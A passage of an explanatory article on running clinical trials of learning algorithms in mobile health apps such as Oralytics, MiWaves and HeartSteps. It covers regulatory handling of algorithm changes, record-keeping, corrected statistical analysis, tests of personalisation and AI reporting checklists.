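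Registration partly helps outsiders to check this. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated versions of each entry, so anyone can see when a team altered it, but the short paragraph describing the treatment has no room for a learning rule. The Oralytics team published detailed descriptions of its whole algorithm in 2024, after the trial had begun. There is no sign that anything improper happened before publication, but a team could remove the doubt by filing a dated copy of its code and settings with the review board before the first participant enrols. The copy could stay sealed until the trial ends if publishing the reward might tempt participants to manipulate it.

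### Learning, repairs and changes to the treatment

Comparing what the software does with what the approved protocol specifies helps distinguish three kinds of change. Oralytics updated its weights each Sunday, as its protocol specified, so the update was planned learning. MiWaves departed from its protocol by using the wrong time of day, so the correction was a repair. If a team wants a different reward or a higher maximum dose, the protocol has to change, and so does the treatment under test.

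| | Protocol amendment | Review board | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned learning | None | Nothing beyond the agreed reports | Nothing further |
| Repair | None, if the protocol describes the intended behaviour | A report, if the fault changed what anyone received | An explanation, if the fault could have affected their health |
| Change to the treatment | Yes | Approval before the change | Renewed consent, if it might affect their willingness to continue |

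US rules forbid changes to approved research without the review board's agreement. The rules predate learning algorithms, so applying them here requires interpretation. Repairing a fault in the algorithm arguably isn't a change in this sense, because it restores the behaviour the board approved. Minor changes can go through expedited review, so asking the board needn't take long.

EU law requires authorisation for a "substantial modification" of a medicines trial, meaning one likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data. A change to the algorithm could meet this definition without harming anyone. In a toothbrushing trial, for example, changing the algorithm's reward could make the data unreliable. For a device study, the sponsor must notify the national authority of a substantial modification and can usually go ahead after 38 days.

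The MRCT Center suggests that boards agree on what would prompt another review and on a plan for returning to an earlier version of the algorithm if performance deteriorates. Writing this plan into the protocol is sensible, because going back to an earlier version would otherwise be an unplanned change.

Some cases are harder to place.

- **A flaw in the design.** The software may do exactly what the protocol says, and the protocol may be wrong, for instance because the penalty for prompting is far too small. Engineers will be inclined to call the correction a bug fix. It is a change to the treatment, and the board should see it first.
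- **Data collected under a fault.** After a repair, the algorithm may still be learning from records with the wrong time of day in them. Correcting those records and leaving them out are both defensible, provided the team chooses without looking at which gives the nicer result, and keeps the originals.
- **Changes made by somebody else.** The maker of a fitness tracker can alter how it counts steps without telling anyone, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. If steps are the reward, the algorithm is then aiming at something slightly different. The team can't prevent this, but it can record the tracker's software version and look for sudden jumps in the readings.

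Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, mention another case from HeartSteps, the walking app. Partway through the trial, the formula that turned the algorithm's estimates into probabilities changed for a small number of users. This was a repair if it brought the software back into line with the protocol, but a change to the treatment if it gave people probabilities that the board hadn't approved. To tell which it was, an outsider needs to know the date of the change and the reason for it.

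### Removing an immediate hazard

The Common Rule and the FDA's regulations allow an investigator to make a change before the board approves it if the change is necessary to eliminate "apparent immediate hazards" to participants. Good Clinical Practice contains the same exception.

After an emergency change, the team must report what it did. In a US drug trial, the sponsor must notify the FDA and the board. In a device trial, the investigator has five working days to tell the sponsor and the board about an emergency departure from the plan. EU law on medicines trials gives sponsors seven days to notify the authorities of urgent safety measures.

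The word "apparent" means that staff can act on a reasonable suspicion, and "necessary" limits what they may do. Suppose an engineer discovers that the cap on an insulin program's total dose isn't working. Moving everyone to the fallback removes the danger, so writing a new cap and restarting the program isn't necessary for that purpose. The restart should wait until the team has tested the repair and told the board, and the FDA too if the agency authorised the study. If a trial has no safe fallback, a rushed repair may be the only way to remove the hazard, which is another good reason to have a fallback.

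For low-risk treatments, the hazard exception covers fewer changes than teams may expect. Getting the time of day wrong in a messaging app isn't a hazard, so the exception couldn't have justified the MiWaves correction. That correction has to be justified as restoring what the board had approved. A team can avoid arguing about this later by asking the board beforehand to approve a repair procedure that covers who may make a repair, what tests it must pass and how soon the board will be told.

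### Change plans that regulators accept in advance

The FDA has a tool designed for software that changes, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress put it into law at the end of 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. The agency's final guidance on plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

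- a description of the planned modifications, including whether people will make them or the software will make them automatically;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that each new version must pass, and how the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The modified device must keep its original intended use. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after it reaches the market doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment.

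The FDA's plan covers only devices that the agency has authorised for sale, not investigational ones. For a significant-risk device in a trial, the investigational plan serves the same purpose, and the sponsor usually needs the FDA's approval to change it. However, the sponsor can change the device without prior approval, and notify the agency within five working days, if the change responds to information gathered during the study and doesn't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. Many software repairs would probably qualify, but a new learning rule would not.

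A trial team can still borrow the format. Its three parts would make a good protocol appendix, and the trial's results could support a change control plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the product. The testing needs adapting, since a person can test a new version every few months but not at 4 a.m. each Sunday. A program could instead run each new policy through a fixed set of test situations and keep the old policy if any choice breaks the action limits.

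Drug trials have a different tool, the adaptive design. The ICH council endorsed a draft guideline on it, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, on 25 June 2025 and put it out for consultation. Eglovitch (2025), in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*, reports that E20 defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" to a trial based on accumulating data. Typical modifications are stopping early, dropping a dose or enrolling more people.

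E20 was written for trials whose design adapts, but a trial like Oralytics can adapt the treatment while keeping its design fixed. An algorithm that only assigns people to drug A or drug B clearly falls within E20's definition of an adaptive design. An algorithm that sets each patient's daily dose arguably does too, because its updates also change the odds of each treatment based on accumulating data. In either case, a sponsor can't use E20 to excuse changes first proposed during the trial, because they were not planned in advance.

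*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised the guideline overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. The extra justification seems reasonable for an algorithm that experiments on patients. E20 was still a draft after the council's June 2026 meeting, where the newly final guideline was an annex on Good Clinical Practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The council met again in November, and the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of a guideline on drug stability. A sponsor should check whether E20 has since become final before relying on its wording.

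### What the team has to save

Researchers have an ethical duty to keep good records. A trial with unusable data fails two of the seven ethical requirements for research, scientific validity and a favourable balance of risk and benefit, because nobody can learn anything from the burden that participants bore. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki similarly requires researchers to design and carry out studies in ways likely to produce reliable knowledge and avoid waste.

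Trella and colleagues list what Oralytics stored, and Ghosh and colleagues add several items from their experience with all three apps. Together they come to this:

| What to save | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| State: the inputs exactly as the algorithm had them, including any estimates that filled gaps | Late data may replace them, and the decision then looks inexplicable |
| Action: the treatment chosen and, separately, what reached the participant | A fault can occur between the two |
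| Probability of each possible action | Analysts use it to correct for the algorithm's preferences |
| Reward, with the raw readings behind it | The main health question usually concerns the readings |
| Policy version: the weights after every update, and the data used for it | It links each choice to the rule that produced it |
| Random seeds, the starting numbers for the computer's random draws | With them, anyone can replay the same draws |
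| Code changes and software packages, with dates and reasons | They distinguish a repair from a redesign |
| The time on the participant's own device | The server's clock includes transmission delays |

The raw readings mattered in Oralytics because the algorithm's reward subtracted a penalty for prompting, while the main analysis concerned only brushing quality. If the team had saved only the reward, it might not have been able to do that analysis.

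Hardware can leave gaps in a trial's records. The Oralytics toothbrush was a commercial product that couldn't store data itself, so some sessions were lost when people docked it badly or the connection failed. The team couldn't change the toothbrush, but after each update the engineers recomputed the weights from the stored data and compared them with the log. The MiWaves team did the same. This check takes little work, and it shows during the trial whether the records are complete enough to reproduce the algorithm's behaviour.

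The probability is the item teams are most likely to think they can leave out. Suppose the log for one evening records that a participant got a prompt and brushed for 95 seconds, but not how likely the prompt was. Knowing that the algorithm sent the prompt reveals little about that probability, just as a coin that lands heads once might have a 30% or a 70% chance of heads. The team can't repeat the decision to find out, because the algorithm's inputs and weights have since changed.

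The only other way to get the probability is to recompute it, which takes the exact inputs, weights and code of that evening. HeartSteps lost some of its inputs when real step counts overwrote the estimates, so recomputing those probabilities gives values based on data the algorithm did not have when it made the decision. The analysis will still run with the wrong probabilities, and the output will not show the error.

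### Why ordinary averages mislead

Ordinary statistical methods usually assume that earlier results did not influence who got treated later. A learning algorithm breaks that assumption by design, and a hypothetical trial with two people is enough to show the problem this causes.

Suppose a message works half the time. The first person gets it. The second person gets it if it worked for the first, and otherwise gets nothing. The team then reports the success rate among people who got the message.

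- Half the time, the first message fails, and the reported rate is 0.
- Half the time, it works. The second result is then a coin toss, so the reported rate is either 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75.

Over many such trials, the average reported rate is (0 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. The treatment looks worse than it is because bad luck at the start ends data collection before later results can offset it, while good luck leads to more data, which dilutes it.

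Exploration raises the average reported rate to 0.425 if the second person gets the message with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. That is still too low, but the team can now correct it, because every choice had some chance of going either way. The correction weights each result by 1 divided by the probability that the person would get the treatment they got. If the second person had a 0.8 chance of getting the message and got it, their result counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. If the chance was 0.2, it counts 5 times, because it also represents, on average, four similar occasions when the algorithm sent nothing. The team then adds up the weighted successes and divides by the two people in the trial. Over many trials, this estimate averages exactly 0.5.

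The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the first message fails and the second one works, the corrected success rate for that trial is (0 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5, or 250%, an impossible figure. Such errors even out in a large trial, but they get worse as the probabilities approach zero, which is one reason for the floor in Oralytics. The weights of 1.25 and 5 come from the saved probabilities, so a team that lost those probabilities couldn't make this correction.

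Margins of error need correcting too. Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy showed in *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) that the standard method can fail when two treatments are equally good. With no better treatment to favour, the algorithm's odds of assigning each one drift differently from trial to trial. The usual formulas can then produce too many false positives, so a useless treatment could pass for a working one.

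Pooling also means that if Ana's results change the shared policy, they change Ben's treatment too, so the two participants' results are no longer independent evidence. A later paper by the same three statisticians works out margins of error that allow for this. A review board doesn't need to follow the mathematics to ask whether the planned analysis accounts for the learning, or to be suspicious if the protocol proposes an ordinary t-test.

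### Did the algorithm really personalise?

A team will also want to know whether the algorithm learned anything. Plotting its estimates over time can mislead, because the algorithm makes random choices and acts on their results, which can produce a convincing trend by chance. The estimated benefit of a message may climb steadily for one person even if messages don't help that person.

*Did we personalize?* offers a test, which works like this:

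1. Pick a measure of apparent learning, such as how much of the time the algorithm estimated that messages help a person.
2. Build a simulated copy of each participant from the trial's data, but remove the benefit of messages.
3. Run the same algorithm on the copies several hundred times, with fresh random choices each time.
4. Compare the real trial with the simulated ones. If simulations without any benefit often look just as impressive, chance is enough to explain the result.

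The researchers tried it on HeartSteps, in which the algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest a walk, and learned separately about each person. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 had an estimate that was positive at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time. About 20% of the 500 simulated trials had at least as many such users, so the count is not strong evidence of personalisation.

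Messages seemed to help 17 of the 18 users nearly always, and none of the simulated trials had that many such users. The simulations instead had many users for whom messages seemed useless. So the algorithm probably did learn that suggestions helped some users, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from splitting an overall count that chance could explain. Taken one at a time, 13 of the 18 users had patterns that chance would rarely produce.

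The test also suggested that the algorithm had learned real differences according to how variable a person's recent activity was and whether the person was at home or work. For a third input, how much the person used the app, the apparent differences were no more common than in the simulations, although the designers had expected that input to be useful.

The Oralytics lessons described earlier came from the same test. Trella and colleagues applied it to 16 situations, made by combining morning or evening, poor or nearly adequate brushing, few or frequent recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before, with 500 simulated trials for each. The three they highlight came out as follows:

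| Time | Recent brushing score | Prompts at recent decision points | Opened the app | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompts help | Real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompts don't help | Real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompts help | Probably chance |

The misleading third pattern may arise partly because the model uses the same weights in every situation, so a real benefit in the evening can also raise the estimate for the morning.

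"Real" here means the algorithm's own randomness can't easily explain the trend. The test doesn't show that anyone brushed better because the algorithm learned, which would take a comparison group. It also relies on the simulated participants resembling the real ones, and with 16 situations examined, one might stand out by luck. Still, a team that intends to call its product "personalised" should run a similar test first, since the word is a claim about what the algorithm learned.

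The test is only as reliable as the records it uses. Ghosh and colleagues had to simulate HeartSteps as its designers intended it to run, with the corrected step counts, because the values the algorithm actually used were no longer available. They also had to ignore the change of formula for a few users.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use checklists, SPIRIT for protocols and CONSORT for results, to make researchers report trials fully. In 2020 an international group published extensions of both for trials of AI, adding 15 items in SPIRIT-AI and 14 in CONSORT-AI. Under these extensions, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained its inputs and handled poor or missing data, what it produced, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also include an analysis of errors and state whether others can access the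 software.

These items suit a fixed program that reads scans, but a learning algorithm has no single version to report. Oralytics had about 40 versions, and MiWaves had a new one every day. Trella and colleagues therefore say that a team must index and save every update, the data used for it, and any changes to the code.

The group considered systems that keep learning but deliberately left them for a later edition, because it saw no tangible examples in healthcare yet. That was a little out of date even then, because in 2017 Elad Yom-Tov and colleagues had published a trial of learning-based exercise messages for people with diabetes. The group did insist that researchers document software updates and identify them by version.

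Both general checklists were revised in April 2025, but the AI extensions still seem to date from 2020. The most useful item for changes during a study is in DECIDE-AI (2022), a checklist for early clinical tests of AI that advises clinicians. Under that item, researchers should report every modification to the system during the study, when and why it was made, and any change in outcomes afterwards. This is at least as important in trials of algorithms that treat people without a clinician's approval.

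A report on a learning algorithm could satisfy every AI item in CONSORT-AI without stating the reward, the limits on the treatment probabilities, the update schedule, whose data the algorithm pooled, or how the analysis allowed for the learning. Each can be stated in a sentence or two. The log of probabilities is too long to print, so the report should state where other researchers can obtain it.
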